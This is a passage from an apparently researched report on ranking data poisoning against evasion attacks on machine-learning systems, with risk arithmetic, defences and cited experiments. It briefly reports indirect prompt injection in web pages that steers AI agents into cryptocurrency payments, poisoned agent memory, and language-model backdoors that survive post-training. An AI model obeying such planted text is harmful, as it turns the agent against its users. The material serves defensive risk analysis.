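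The participants' difficulty in noticing evasion is also surprising, because operators usually find poisoning harder to recognise. One participant attributed this to timing, since anyone who opened the application after the five hours would no longer see the false price on the main screen. A poisoned model stays visibly odd until someone resets it. But the participants were not typical victims, because the researchers had told them to watch for attacks, offered them £10 for each one they diagnosed, and given them a live demonstration of open poisoning, which they then found the easiest attack to spot.

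Resetting a model takes a few seconds but erases everything the household has taught it. Resets of single profiles rose from an average of 0.7 before the attacks began to 6.1 afterwards, although each household suffered only four poisonings. Some of the extra resets were probably false alarms, since several participants treated any unusual reading as proof of an attack. Resetting during an attack was useless because the remaining false settings went into the new model. One participant stopped teaching the system because another attack might undo the work, a loss that a count of wrong temperatures would not include.

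### How many decisions poisoning spoils

Poisoning reaches furthest when many people depend on one model. When Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes in 2008, they imagined an organisation that trained a single filter on everyone's mail. In one version of the attack, adding 101 messages, each containing 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups, to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were only about 1% of the training set, but they were so long that they made up a much larger share of its words. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

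*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes a slightly older test with less extreme messages. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam and measured the filter's precision, the percentage of blocked messages that are spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one trial and from 94% to 84% in another, so a larger share of the blocked messages were legitimate.

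Both tests are old and concern small filters. Federated learning gives a better idea of what an attacker with modest resources can do to a model with millions of users. Each user's phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes, called an update. A central server averages the updates to produce the next version of the model. Google's keyboard application uses federated learning to predict the next word.

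An attacker can either feed false data to phones or break into them and send false updates directly. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that a realistic attacker could feed false data to at most 0.1% of devices and break into at most 0.01%, because breaking into phones is expensive. Earlier attack papers had assumed up to 25%, or 250 million phones for a keyboard application with a billion installations. The table shows accuracy when the server simply averages the updates it receives.

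| Task | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Classifying shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. This is fair when the server uses a low-overhead defence, such as a limit on the size of any one update. Against such defences, attackers who controlled 1% of devices usually reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Capping the amount of data each device could contribute was also very effective against false data. But the conclusion overstates the robustness of plain averaging, which lost ten points of accuracy on a handwriting task when attackers controlled one device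 in 10,000.

Even the two-point loss from false data could be severe. On a service that makes 100 million predictions a day, it means two million more errors daily, spread over all users. The loss could also last a long time, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, because a provider that never had a model with 85% accuracy won't know that 81% is too low. A two-point loss that runs for a month does more damage than a ten-point loss that the provider repairs after two days.

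Attackers can also design poison to be hard to notice. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought 15 attacks and 17 defences for federated learning into one benchmark, because earlier researchers had mostly tested them separately and under inconsistent conditions. In one of the attacks, the attacker chooses a false update that is no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. A server that looks for outliers will have trouble finding it. However, the attacker must know what the honest updates look like, which is hard for somebody who controls one phone in 10,000.

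### Poison diluted by clean data

Later clean data can repair a poisoned model even if nobody noticed the attack. In the toy spam filter, the poisoning attack raised the score of the honest message "invoice for the meeting" from −7 to +1. Suppose that the table's original counts are one ordinary week's mail, that the attacker stops after that week, and that the service keeps all its mail for training. One ordinary week after the attack, the honest message scores −0.8 and reaches the inbox. Its score is −3 four weeks after the attack and −4.4 after nine. An honest message with "invoice" but not "meeting" stays blocked for a week longer.

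The effect of a poisoning attack depends on how much old mail the service keeps for training. If the filter trains only on the latest week's mail, the next retraining completely removes the attack's effect. But the attacker then has to outweigh only one week's mail, so each new attack takes less effort.

Dilution also works only if the later data is labelled correctly. If the service treats every message left in the junk folder as spam, the legitimate "invoice" messages it blocks return to the training data labelled as spam. These mislabelled messages keep the poisoning in effect after the attacker stops.

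How fast clean data cancels poison also depends on the task. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies simple classifiers that update after every example, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and proves results for two artificial tasks. In the first, a single feature, either +1 or −1, determines the answer, so any clean example teaches the model everything it needs. The attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. The second task has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples.

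This is because in the second task the model sees about 10,000 clean examples before the same feature appears again. In that time the attacker sends about 1,000 poisoned examples, each of which can push every feature slightly the wrong way.

Wang and colleagues then poisoned 10% of the examples in streams of real data. They counted errors on clean examples over the whole stream, which measures severity better than the final model's accuracy because it includes the period before the model recovers. The model made the fewest errors on a breast-cancer diagnosis task with nine features and the most on film reviews, with two image tasks in between. On film reviews, weak defences let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned examples.

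They also compared three filters that discard suspicious examples. The best one checked each example's position along the line between the centres of the two classes. Most filters worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Stricter filters discarded so much data that the model learned slowly, which also slowed its recovery.

This evidence comes from small linear models, and newer work is mixed. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the effect of false data planted once, before federated learning starts, may fade quickly, while an attacker who keeps sending false updates can sustain the damage throughout training. Zhang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack designed to last longer. The attacker puts the backdoor in model parameters that honest devices rarely change, so honest updates seldom overwrite it.

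Recent experiments on language models also had mixed results. Post-training removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted, but not Hu and colleagues' backdoor. An operator can reasonably expect dilution to weaken crude poison on an easy task, but not a carefully made backdoor.

Timing matters to the attacker for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues evaluated the final model instead of performance over the whole stream, they put all the poison at the end, where earlier work had shown it to be most effective. In an online application, if poison arrives just before a model's last training run, no later clean data can counteract it.

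### Checks before release

If a check before release catches the poison, the attack causes no wrong decisions, and its severity is limited to the delayed update and the work of cleaning the data. Nelson and colleagues tested such a check. For each incoming message, they trained one small filter with the message and one without it, then compared how well the two filters sorted 50 other messages. They rejected the message if it clearly made the sorting worse. They repeated the comparison on five random samples.

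The check caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The test was small, with only 20 messages in each training sample, and the attack messages were easy to catch because each contained tens of thousands of words. The check could not distinguish ordinary spam from messages aimed at one future email, such as a rival's bid. The targeted messages do little harm to mail that has already arrived, so a test on that mail does not reveal them.

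A filter can also be hard to repair once it has learned from poisoned data. When Nelson and colleagues let SpamBayes adjust its cut-off scores to that data, the filter no longer sent legitimate mail to the spam folder. But even at 1% poisoning it marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### What rollback recovers

Repairing a poisoned model usually starts with rollback, putting an earlier version back into service. This is quick if the operator has kept old versions and knows when the poison arrived. But if an attack began six weeks ago and the operator keeps only four weeks of models, every saved version may be poisoned. An older model also lacks what the filter has since learned from honest users, so it may let through new kinds of spam until the next retraining. That retraining will bring the attack back unless someone first removes the poison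 from the data lake.

Removing poison does not always restore the model. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, took a dataset of emails and one of molecules and changed between 2% and 11% of the training labels from positive to negative, choosing the records whose false labels seemed likely to do the most harm. For the emails, this meant labelling spam as legitimate. They then measured recall, the share of positive records that the model finds or, for the emails, the share of spam caught.

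| Training data | Recall, emails | Recall, molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.918 | 0.941 |
| Poisoned | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| Poisoned, with every false record deleted | 0.874 | 0.841 |

Deleting exactly the relabelled records recovered about 60% of the loss on the emails and about a third on the molecules. Recovery was only partial because the records were genuine, so deleting them also removed useful examples. Restoring the correct labels would bring back the original training set. If the attacker had added new records, as outsiders usually do in an online application, deleting them would be enough. An operator therefore needs to know whether an attack added or changed data before planning the repair. In practice, operators never know exactly which records are false.

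Bena and colleagues also tried to limit the harm without identifying the poison. They gave each training record a suspicion score based on its distance from the model's decision boundary and from other records of each class. They then split the data into parts, put the most suspicious records in only one part, trained a model on each, and combined the models' predictions by voting. They call the score a "risk", but it measures how likely a record is to be poisoned, not how much harm it would do.

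On the emails, the best version raised recall by 0.02 on average over a single undefended model. Almost all the gain came at 6% poisoning or more, and at 5% or less the risk-based versions averaged slightly worse than no defence. On the molecules, the approach reduced recall even when the researchers identified the false records for the system, because the dataset was small and those records fell in a few clusters. The researchers tuned the suspicion thresholds separately for each attack, which a real operator could not do without knowing which attack to expect.

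An earlier method uses a hash to split the data among the models, assigning records without regard to their content. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, found that even a very small group of models trained this way protected against labels flipped at random. In the 2025 test, where the attacker chose which labels to flip, the same method improved recall by only 0.014. Splitting the data appears to reduce the harm from random flips more than from flips the attacker chooses.

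### Evasion that outlasts the attack

A single evasion can do more harm than a poisoned model. Suppose one disguised file gets past a company's email attachment filter. The filter may classify the next million attachments correctly, but if an employee opens that file, an intruder may spend weeks inside the company's network. Recovery requires finding the intruder and rebuilding machines, and correcting the filter does not speed this up. For an attack like this, Tn and Tr must refer to the resulting intrusion, and each wrong decision must be weighted by the harm it does.

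Evasion can also spread. In the toy filter, adding "invoice meeting" to a message lowers its score by 7, so the trick works for any spam that scores +7 or less. Once one spammer discovers the trick, others can copy it. When it is public, the number of wrong decisions depends on how many people use it, and the harm continues until the operator changes the model. The severity of evasion then follows the same formula as that of poisoning. The repair may also be similar, because the successful messages can enter the training data with false labels.

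The heating study included a third way for evasion to spread, through an input that many users share. An attacker who alters one price feed, exchange rate or weather forecast can mislead every decision that depends on it.

### Why average accuracy misstates severity

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, treats all errors as equally harmful. If the model makes nk errors of kind k and each does harm hk, then

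harm = n1 × h1 + n2 × h2 + …,

while accuracy depends only on the total number of errors. The two give the same ranking of attacks only if every kind of error does about the same harm.

In the experiment by Bena and colleagues, poisoning reduced recall much more than accuracy. Averaged over both datasets, all poisoning levels and both ways of choosing records, accuracy fell from about 0.92 to 0.86, so errors nearly doubled. Recall fell from 0.93 to 0.785, so the share of positives that the model missed tripled, from 7% to 21.5%. Precision rose slightly. An operator who monitored only accuracy or only precision would therefore underestimate the damage.

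The gap between the fall in recall and the fall in accuracy would be much wider in most real applications, because the researchers balanced their datasets so that half the records were positive. Suppose a malware filter suffers the same fall in recall, and one file in 100 is malicious. Among a million files, it would miss 2,150 malicious ones instead of 700. Accuracy would fall by only 0.145 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

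Targeted poisoning is the extreme case. Nelson and colleagues used 300 messages to target each future email, in a mailbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Losing one email has no visible effect on average accuracy, but a company may lose a contract because of it. The operator would be more likely to notice if it tracked blocked mail for each business customer, although one missing message might still not stand out.

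Accuracy can also make an attack look worse than it is. A ten-point fall in the accuracy of a keyboard's next-word predictions would be among the largest losses in any of these experiments. It would affect every user, but each error would mean only a few extra taps.

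## Ranking poisoning and evasion for one application

An operator can compare poisoning and evasion on one application by multiplying likelihood by severity. For a given period,

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success.

Risk analysts outside machine learning use the same arithmetic. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard for describing information risk, calls the three factors threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, multiplies the number of incidents expected in a year by the cost of each incident.

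A ranking made for one operator does not transfer well to others. In ENISA's example, a stolen laptop costs one firm €2,000 for a replacement and costs another firm, which keeps sensitive information on its laptops, €100,000. Kerkdijk, Tesink and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-Based Prioritization of Cybersecurity Threats*, scored two kinds of malware for two fictitious banks. LockerGoga, which encrypts files for ransom, ranked as the bigger threat to a small local bank, and Emotet, which began as a tool for stealing bank details, ranked as the bigger threat to an international one, though the differences were small.

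### A marketplace with invented figures

Suppose a marketplace ranks products by their reviews and retrains its review model every week on the reviews and complaints it has received. Anyone with an account can post a review without buying anything, so a fake review costs much less here than it cost the charger seller. All the figures are invented.

Sellers post 2,000 fake reviews a month. The model accepts 20% of them, and each accepted fake does $15 of harm, mostly in refunds to disappointed buyers. Evasion therefore costs

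2,000 × 0.20 × $15 = $6,000 a month.

Poisoning is rarer. In any month there is a 4% chance that somebody runs a campaign of false complaints to teach the model that honest reviews of certain products are fake. A campaign has a 25% chance of working. If it works, the marketplace loses $10,000 a day in sales for 40 days, until staff notice and replace the model. Poisoning therefore costs

0.04 × 0.25 × $10,000 × 40 = $4,000 a month.

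Evasion leads, and the table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, to put poisoning ahead.

| Factor | Estimate | Poisoning leads if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews a month | 2,000 | below 1,333 |
| Share of fakes accepted | 20% | below 13.3% |
| Harm per accepted fake | $15 | below $10 |
| Monthly chance of a campaign | 4% | above 6% |
| Chance that a campaign works | 25% | above 37.5% |
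| Harm per day of poisoning | $10,000 | above $15,000 |
| Days until staff replace the model | 40 | above 60 |

Because the formula multiplies its estimates, any one poisoning estimate would have to rise by half to reverse the order on its own. But if all four are 11% too low, poisoning ranks above evasion. The operator needs to know which estimates could be wrong by half. Staff can estimate the number of fake reviews by checking a sample. They have much less evidence for the monthly chance of a campaign, since 4% means one campaign in about two years and 6% means one in about 17 months.

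### Two defences that save the same amount

The operator is considering a set of account limits and a release check that would test each week's new model before it goes live. Bursztein recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed, and keeping a "golden dataset" of attacks and ordinary content that every new model must classify correctly. Suppose the check would cut the duration of a successful poisoning from 40 days to 10, because a gradual campaign might get through one weekly check but not two. The expected loss from poisoning would then fall from $4,000 a month to $1,000.

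Limiting how many reviews a new account can post would halve the share of fakes that get through. The expected loss from evasion would fall from $6,000 to $3,000 a month.

Each defence prevents $3,000 of losses a month, so the cheaper one is the better buy, even though evasion causes larger losses than poisoning. The more damaging attack may not have the more valuable defence, because defences differ in the share of the loss they prevent.

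ENISA's guide expresses the comparison as a return on security investment:

return = (loss avoided − cost of the defence) / cost of the defence.

In its example, a firm suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each. An anti-virus product that costs €25,000 a year and blocks 80% of them prevents €60,000 in losses, a return of 140%. If the marketplace's release check costs $1,000 a month and the account limits cost $2,000, including the cost of turning away honest reviewers, the return is 200% for the check and 50% for the limits.

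The FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* criticises this formula as easy to calculate but missing crucial factors. A percentage conceals the size of the saving. A defence that costs $100 and avoids $500 has a return of 400% but leaves the marketplace only $400 better off, against $2,000 for the release check. A defence with a low return can still be worth buying if the budget covers it. The marketplace should buy both, since each avoids more than it costs and they act on different attacks. It should also recalculate after each purchase, because once the account limits are in place, evasion costs $3,000 a month and poisoning, at $4,000, becomes the larger loss.

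The loss avoided can be negative. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) measured how several defences changed the error of poisoned models that predict a number, such as a price. When the researchers made the poison as hard to detect as they could, most of the defences increased the error compared with no defence. An operator therefore needs to test an estimate like "halves evasion success" on their own system before using it in the formula.

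According to ENISA, a 2002 economic model by Gordon and Loeb implies that a firm should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on protection. The marketplace expects to lose $10,000 a month to the two attacks, so its limit would be $3,700 a month. But ENISA also cites a later study which found that there may be no fixed percentage, and the marketplace is better off comparing the defences available to it.

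### A loss that arrives all at once

The two expected losses are similar in size, but evasion losses are steady while poisoning losses are rare and large. If fakes succeed or fail independently, evasion costs the marketplace between about $5,500 and $6,500 in almost every month. Poisoning costs $400,000 in one month out of 100, on average, and nothing in the others. The chance of at least one successful poisoning campaign is about 11% over a year and 45% over five years.

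A company with millions in reserve can treat poisoning and evasion as comparable threats. A company with $150,000 in the bank would survive any likely amount of evasion, but one successful poisoning would bankrupt it. It has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to avoid that outcome, as people do when they buy insurance. This is a reason to prefer the release check to the account limits, because the release check cuts the worst-case loss from $400,000 to $100,000 and the account limits leave it unchanged.

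Evasion can also cause rare, large losses. Raff and colleagues report that fraudsters obtained $77 million in the Chinese facial-recognition fraud. An analyst who models evasion only as frequent small errors would miss such cases, so the threat analysis should list them separately, with their own likelihood and severity.

### Attackers who switch

The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but attackers decide how often to try and which attack to use. Suppose the account limits make fake reviews so unrewarding that some sellers turn to poisoning, and the monthly chance of a campaign rises from 4% to 8%. Evasion now costs $3,000 a month and poisoning $8,000. The marketplace loses $11,000 a month, compared with $10,000 without the limits, and has also paid for the limits. The limits no longer reduce losses once the chance of a campaign reaches 7%.

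The release check is less vulnerable to attackers switching methods in this example. Poisoners blocked by the check would have to post an extra 1,000 fake reviews a month to cancel its saving, and staff would probably notice a 50% increase.

Bursztein describes a real case of attackers adapting in this way. Services limit how much each account or internet address can do, and he thinks the spread of these limits is a major cause of the black market in accounts and addresses. The limits still help, because accounts cost money, but an operator who judges their benefit by the first month after launch will probably overestimate it.

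*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates the problem with an attacker who has the resources for either attack A, with a 30% chance of success, or attack B, with a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the death toll of either to 200,000.

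Since B is the attacker's better bet, a conventional analysis predicts B and puts all the protection there. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B would work will try A if it would not, which has a 40% chance of happening. In that case, protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn very little in advance, protecting only against B is better, so the right defence depends on what attackers can find out. People who post fake reviews find out a great deal, because they can see whether each review appears.

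Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, recommends predicting the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing the defence that looks best after that response. For the marketplace, this means estimating the chance of a campaign separately for each option, instead of using 4% throughout.

Cox also criticises the product formula for ignoring correlations between its factors, which The Open Group's standard assumes are independent. Suppose the marketplace's model accepts 30% of fakes in half the months, and sellers respond by posting 3,000 a month. In the other months it accepts 10% and they post 1,000. The averages are still 2,000 fakes and 20%, so the formula gives $6,000. The true average loss is $7,500, because sellers post most when the model is weakest.

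### Guesses and ranges

ENISA's guide reprints an example by the security writer Bruce Schneier that shows how easily a calculation can change when nobody has measured its inputs. A firm estimates that an embarrassing security incident would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, so preventing it is worth $2,000 a year. If the finance director thinks the incident would cost only $10 million, the budget halves. If a vendor finds a web page that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, the budget rises tenfold.

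ENISA advises organisations to estimate how often attacks will happen from their own history. A website that suffered six denial-of-service attacks in five years should expect 1.2 a year. This works for fake reviews, which are plentiful, but it is little help with poisoning. An operator facing a 4% monthly chance of a poisoning campaign would have a 38% chance of seeing none in two years, and one facing 6% would have a 23% chance, so two years without a campaign hardly distinguish the two rates. The operator may also have failed to notice a campaign.

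The Open Group recommends stating an estimate as a range. Its example is a 10% to 20% chance of an earthquake that does between $1,000 and $5 million of damage to a data centre. Such an estimate is accurate if the actual result falls inside the range. A range that wide may be of little use in planning, but it truthfully reflects what the analyst knows.

For the marketplace, suppose the true value of each factor could be as low as half the estimate or as high as double it. The exception is the chance of a campaign, which could be anywhere from 1% to 16%. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent, the results are as follows. (The calculation uses lognormal distributions, which suit factors that multiply.)

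| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Single-figure estimate | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 90% range | $1,800 to $20,000 | $640 to $25,000 |
| Average | $7,800 | $7,400 |

Evasion is the costlier attack in only about 62% of cases. The average losses are higher than the point estimates because the true loss can't be below zero but can be several times the estimate. The average rises more for poisoning because its ranges are wider, so the gap between the attacks shrinks from $2,000 to $400.

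This uncertainty affects the choice of defences less than it affects the ranking. The release check, at $1,000 a month, pays for itself in about 84% of cases, and the account limits, at $2,000, in about 71%. With the other estimates unchanged, the release check is worth buying as long as the monthly chance of a campaign is above 1.3%. Finding out whether the true chance is 4% or 6% would settle which attack ranks first but would not change the purchase. Brown and Cox argue that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. An operator with little time for research should start with the estimates that could change one.

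### Six applications compared

The table gives a likely ranking of poisoning and evasion for six common kinds of application. These rankings are judgements based on evidence about access, incidents and severity, so an operator with real figures should use those figures instead.

| Application | Attack that probably leads | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that retrains on users' reports | Evasion, because spammers try it constantly | Poisoning that blocks legitimate mail for weeks before anyone notices |
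| Bank's fraud detector | Evasion, because the first missed transfer already loses money | Missed frauds staying in the training data as legitimate, so that later thefts can grow |
| Recommender that learns from clicks and ratings | Poisoning, because outsiders' clicks and ratings are its training data | Ranking items by their content, or letting each user's clicks affect only that user |
| Malware scanner on customers' computers | Evasion, because attackers can test files on their own copy | Learning automatically from files that strangers submit |
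| Chatbot with a fixed model | Evasion, because users cannot reach the training data | Training on users' conversations or votes |
| Assistant that reads the web | Evasion, through instructions planted in web pages | Retraining on the pages it reads or on its own conversations |

For the spam filter, evasion is so much more common than poisoning that poisoning can rank first only if it is severe enough to make up the difference. Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes showed that this is possible.

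Poisoning and evasion rank closer together for the fraud detector than they appear to, because successful evasion can poison the training data. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated criminals who had taken over the accounts of 30 bank customers. The criminals could not alter the bank's labels, but they made transfers that resembled each victim's usual behaviour. The detector learned from the transfers it missed as if they were legitimate, which let the criminals gradually steal more.

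The experiments used two real sets of bank transactions with artificial frauds added. When the criminals had little or only partial knowledge of the system, the bank detected the attack 55% to 91% of the time, but attacks still lasted up to a couple of months and stole €41,995 to €388,342 on average, depending on the set-up. Most of that loss came after evasion had turned into poisoning, at least if the thefts grew as the researchers intended. A bank that reviews missed transfers only every few months should therefore probably rank poisoning above evasion.

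Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that adds artificial frauds with correct labels to the training data. Against criminals with limited knowledge, it stopped some attacks completely and in worse cases cut the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. It also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank would have to subtract the cost of those alarms, in staff time and annoyed customers, from the loss avoided.

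Recommenders are the exception in the table because outsiders' behaviour directly shapes the rankings. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group from the 4chan message board left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in Google's and Apple's app stores. They needed no technical skill, and each rating was a valid submission. A system that learns individual tastes may be harder to manipulate than these simple app rankings, but attackers have the same access to it.

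Attackers can now buy help evading malware scanners. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the main anti-virus products, and others that repackage it until none detects it, some with a warranty. One missed file can lead to a long intrusion, so evasion ranks above poisoning here on both likelihood and severity.

The chatbot's place in the table depends on whether its operator trains it on what users submit, a decision the operator can change in an afternoon. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies how attackers can choose the most effective poisoned examples, notes that pipelines for fine-tuning language models routinely take in untrusted data. It reports that a successful attack takes about 76 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) for one small benchmark. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $230, so the cost of computing would deter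 few attackers once the operator begins training on user submissions.

Evidence that criminals are interested in attacking assistants that read the web has grown during 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes criminals developing tools for such attacks. An operator should therefore not assume that the number of attempts is close to zero, but it still has to estimate that number and the chance of success from its own logs and tests.

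Some assistants also keep a long-term memory of what they have read and done. Planted text that enters this memory still counts as evasion, but it can mislead the assistant long after the web page has gone. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on AI agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July. The operator of an assistant with a memory should estimate how long evasion lasts in days or weeks, as for poisoning, rather than per page read.

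### Whether most firms need robust models

Raff and colleagues used a similar calculation to argue that most companies do not need robust models, meaning models trained to resist adversarial attacks. They compare a normal model, which attackers always defeat, with a robust one, which makes no more errors on attacks than on ordinary inputs but is less accurate overall. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when

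z = A × p.

If the normal model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. That is before counting the computation needed to train it, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training.

Few robust models come close to this threshold. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Weng and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90% to 79.3%. By the formula, attacks would have to make up about 12% of inputs to justify the loss. The real threshold is higher, about 18%, because the formula assumes that attacks do not reduce the robust model's accuracy, but the model classified only 48.9% of evasive images correctly.

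The result is sensitive to the assumption that all errors cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a bank lends to an honest person by mistake, it may get the money back, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. Writing ca for the cost of an error on an attack and cn for the cost of an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = p × ca × A / (cn × (1 − p) + ca × p).

If an error on an attack does ten times as much harm as an error on an ordinary input, the robust model in the first example can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95, so it is worth building at any accuracy above 86.3%. An operator considering a robust model should therefore first estimate how much more harm an error on an attack does.

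Raff and colleagues think most firms should begin with ordinary controls, such as requiring a credit card or a key to use the model, adding simple hand-written rules, and retraining often enough that an attack soon stops working. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which limits how large p can be. To guard against poisoning, they recommend digitally signing each piece of training data and its label, which reveals any later change.

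Raff and colleagues allow several exceptions. Governments face attacks from other states, and banks face constant attacks because the rewards are high. An attack on a firm that supplies models to other firms can spread to all its customers. They also consider a robust model hard to avoid when customers run the software on their own machines. In one of their cases, people took apart a product from the anti-virus company Cylance, found the list it used to recognise harmless files, and copied strings from the list into malicious ones. They recommend that exposed organisations use robust models for the systems most at risk according to a risk assessment.

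Their treatment of poisoning is much less convincing. They rate the probability of poisoning as close to zero at every level of attacker knowledge, and say they based the ratings on their own judgement. Bursztein reports at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, so for Gmail an attempt in a given month was more likely than not.

Two choices by Raff and colleagues may explain the gap. They searched for recorded attacks but excluded those that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, and reported finding no poisoning by attackers without inside knowledge. Strangers usually rely on human effort to poison an application that learns from its users. Raff and colleagues also assumed that a poisoner alters data the firm has already collected. A signature reveals that kind of tampering, but a false complaint from a real account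 would carry a valid signature.

Their estimate also shows the danger of rounding a small probability to zero. They multiply the cost of a poisoning attack, which they describe as large, by a probability of about zero and conclude that the exposure is about zero. In the invented marketplace, many people would round the 1% monthly chance of a successful poisoning to zero, but the expected loss is $4,000 a month.

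Ordinary controls can also address poisoning, so this evidence does not make a robust model the right answer. For Gmail, Bursztein proposes controls such as capping how much any one user can contribute to the training data and comparing each new model with the last. Raff and colleagues say that curating the incoming data and having a person approve each update would have greatly reduced the risk to Tay, at a minor cost compared with the damage. The evidence supports their advice for most firms, provided that a firm whose model learns from strangers treats poisoning as a real threat and chooses some of its ordinary controls to meet it.

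The advice is also temporary. Raff and colleagues expect that if a firm improves only its conventional security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so they want every firm to include robustness in its long-term plan. In their formula, p rises as the firm closes other routes, so a robust model that isn't justified this year may be justified later.

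## Deciding by rules and by experience

An operator can also choose defences by following an existing checklist or by asking people who have dealt with attacks before. Neither method requires estimating an expected loss, so the operator doesn't have to guess how often poisoning campaigns happen.

### Four approaches from 1998

The ISO/IEC technical report *Guidelines for the management of IT Security* (1998), since withdrawn, describes four ways to decide what protection a computer system needs. They differ in how deeply an organisation analyses its risks.

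In the baseline approach, the organisation gives all its systems the same standard safeguards, whatever risks each one faces. Without assessing threats, staff pick the safeguards that apply to their system from a catalogue and add any that are missing. The catalogue can come from a standards body, an industry group or another company of similar size and business. The informal approach relies on individuals' knowledge and experience and follows no structured method. Detailed risk analysis values each system's assets and assesses the threats and vulnerabilities that affect them. The combined approach starts with a quick look at every system, then uses detailed analysis for the important or exposed ones and the baseline for the rest.

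The rule-based approach means choosing defences from a fixed list, such as a standard, a law or a checklist. It corresponds to ISO/IEC's baseline approach, except that some lists are compulsory. The experience-based approach means choosing defences using expert judgement and memory of past incidents. It is ISO/IEC's informal approach.

A manager at the marketplace who follows rules might find "restrict access to the training data" in a catalogue, confirm that only three engineers can open the file, and mark the item as done. The head of moderation, relying on experience, might remember that last December's fake reviews came from new accounts and limit new accounts. Neither has asked how likely a campaign of false complaints is, or what it would cost.

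A rule rests on a threat analysis of a typical system, so it helps the marketplace only as far as the marketplace resembles that system. When someone decides by experience, the analysis is in that person's head. ISO/IEC warns that this makes spending hard to justify, lets prejudice in, and causes trouble when the person leaves. It also warns that informal analysts have tended to fix vulnerabilities without asking whether anybody was likely to exploit them. This is a particular danger in machine learning, because an analyst looking for weaknesses can find some way to fool almost any model.

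Security teams probably mix the two approaches. For *Event-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Wan Mohamad, Abd Rahim and Abdul Molok (2025) interviewed ten security experts, mostly from Malaysian public bodies, about how organisations identify possible attacks. Nine pointed to past incidents and logs, nine to current attack trends, and six to brainstorming among departments. All ten also valued the examples of attackers in ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on managing information security risk, though seven wanted other sources as well. The study concerns security in general, and many answers describe what organisations should do, which may differ from what they do.

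The charger seller fits one of the eight kinds of attacker given as examples in ISO/IEC 27005, a kind that includes dishonest customers and unfair competitors. But the methods listed for that kind are using attack kits from the internet, hiring a specialist and corrupting an insider, so a team working from this general list would find the seller but not the fake reviews.

### Evasion and poisoning on OWASP's lists

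OWASP has one security list for machine learning in general and another for software built on language models. The first, the *Machine Learning Security Top 10*, is a draft (OWASP, 2023). Evasion is number 1, under the name "input manipulation". Poisoning appears in several entries, including data poisoning at number 2, model skewing at number 8 and model poisoning at number 10.

The numbering looks like a ranking, but the scores in the draft do not support it.

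| Entry | Ease of attack | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input manipulation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2. Data poisoning | 3 | 4 | 12 |
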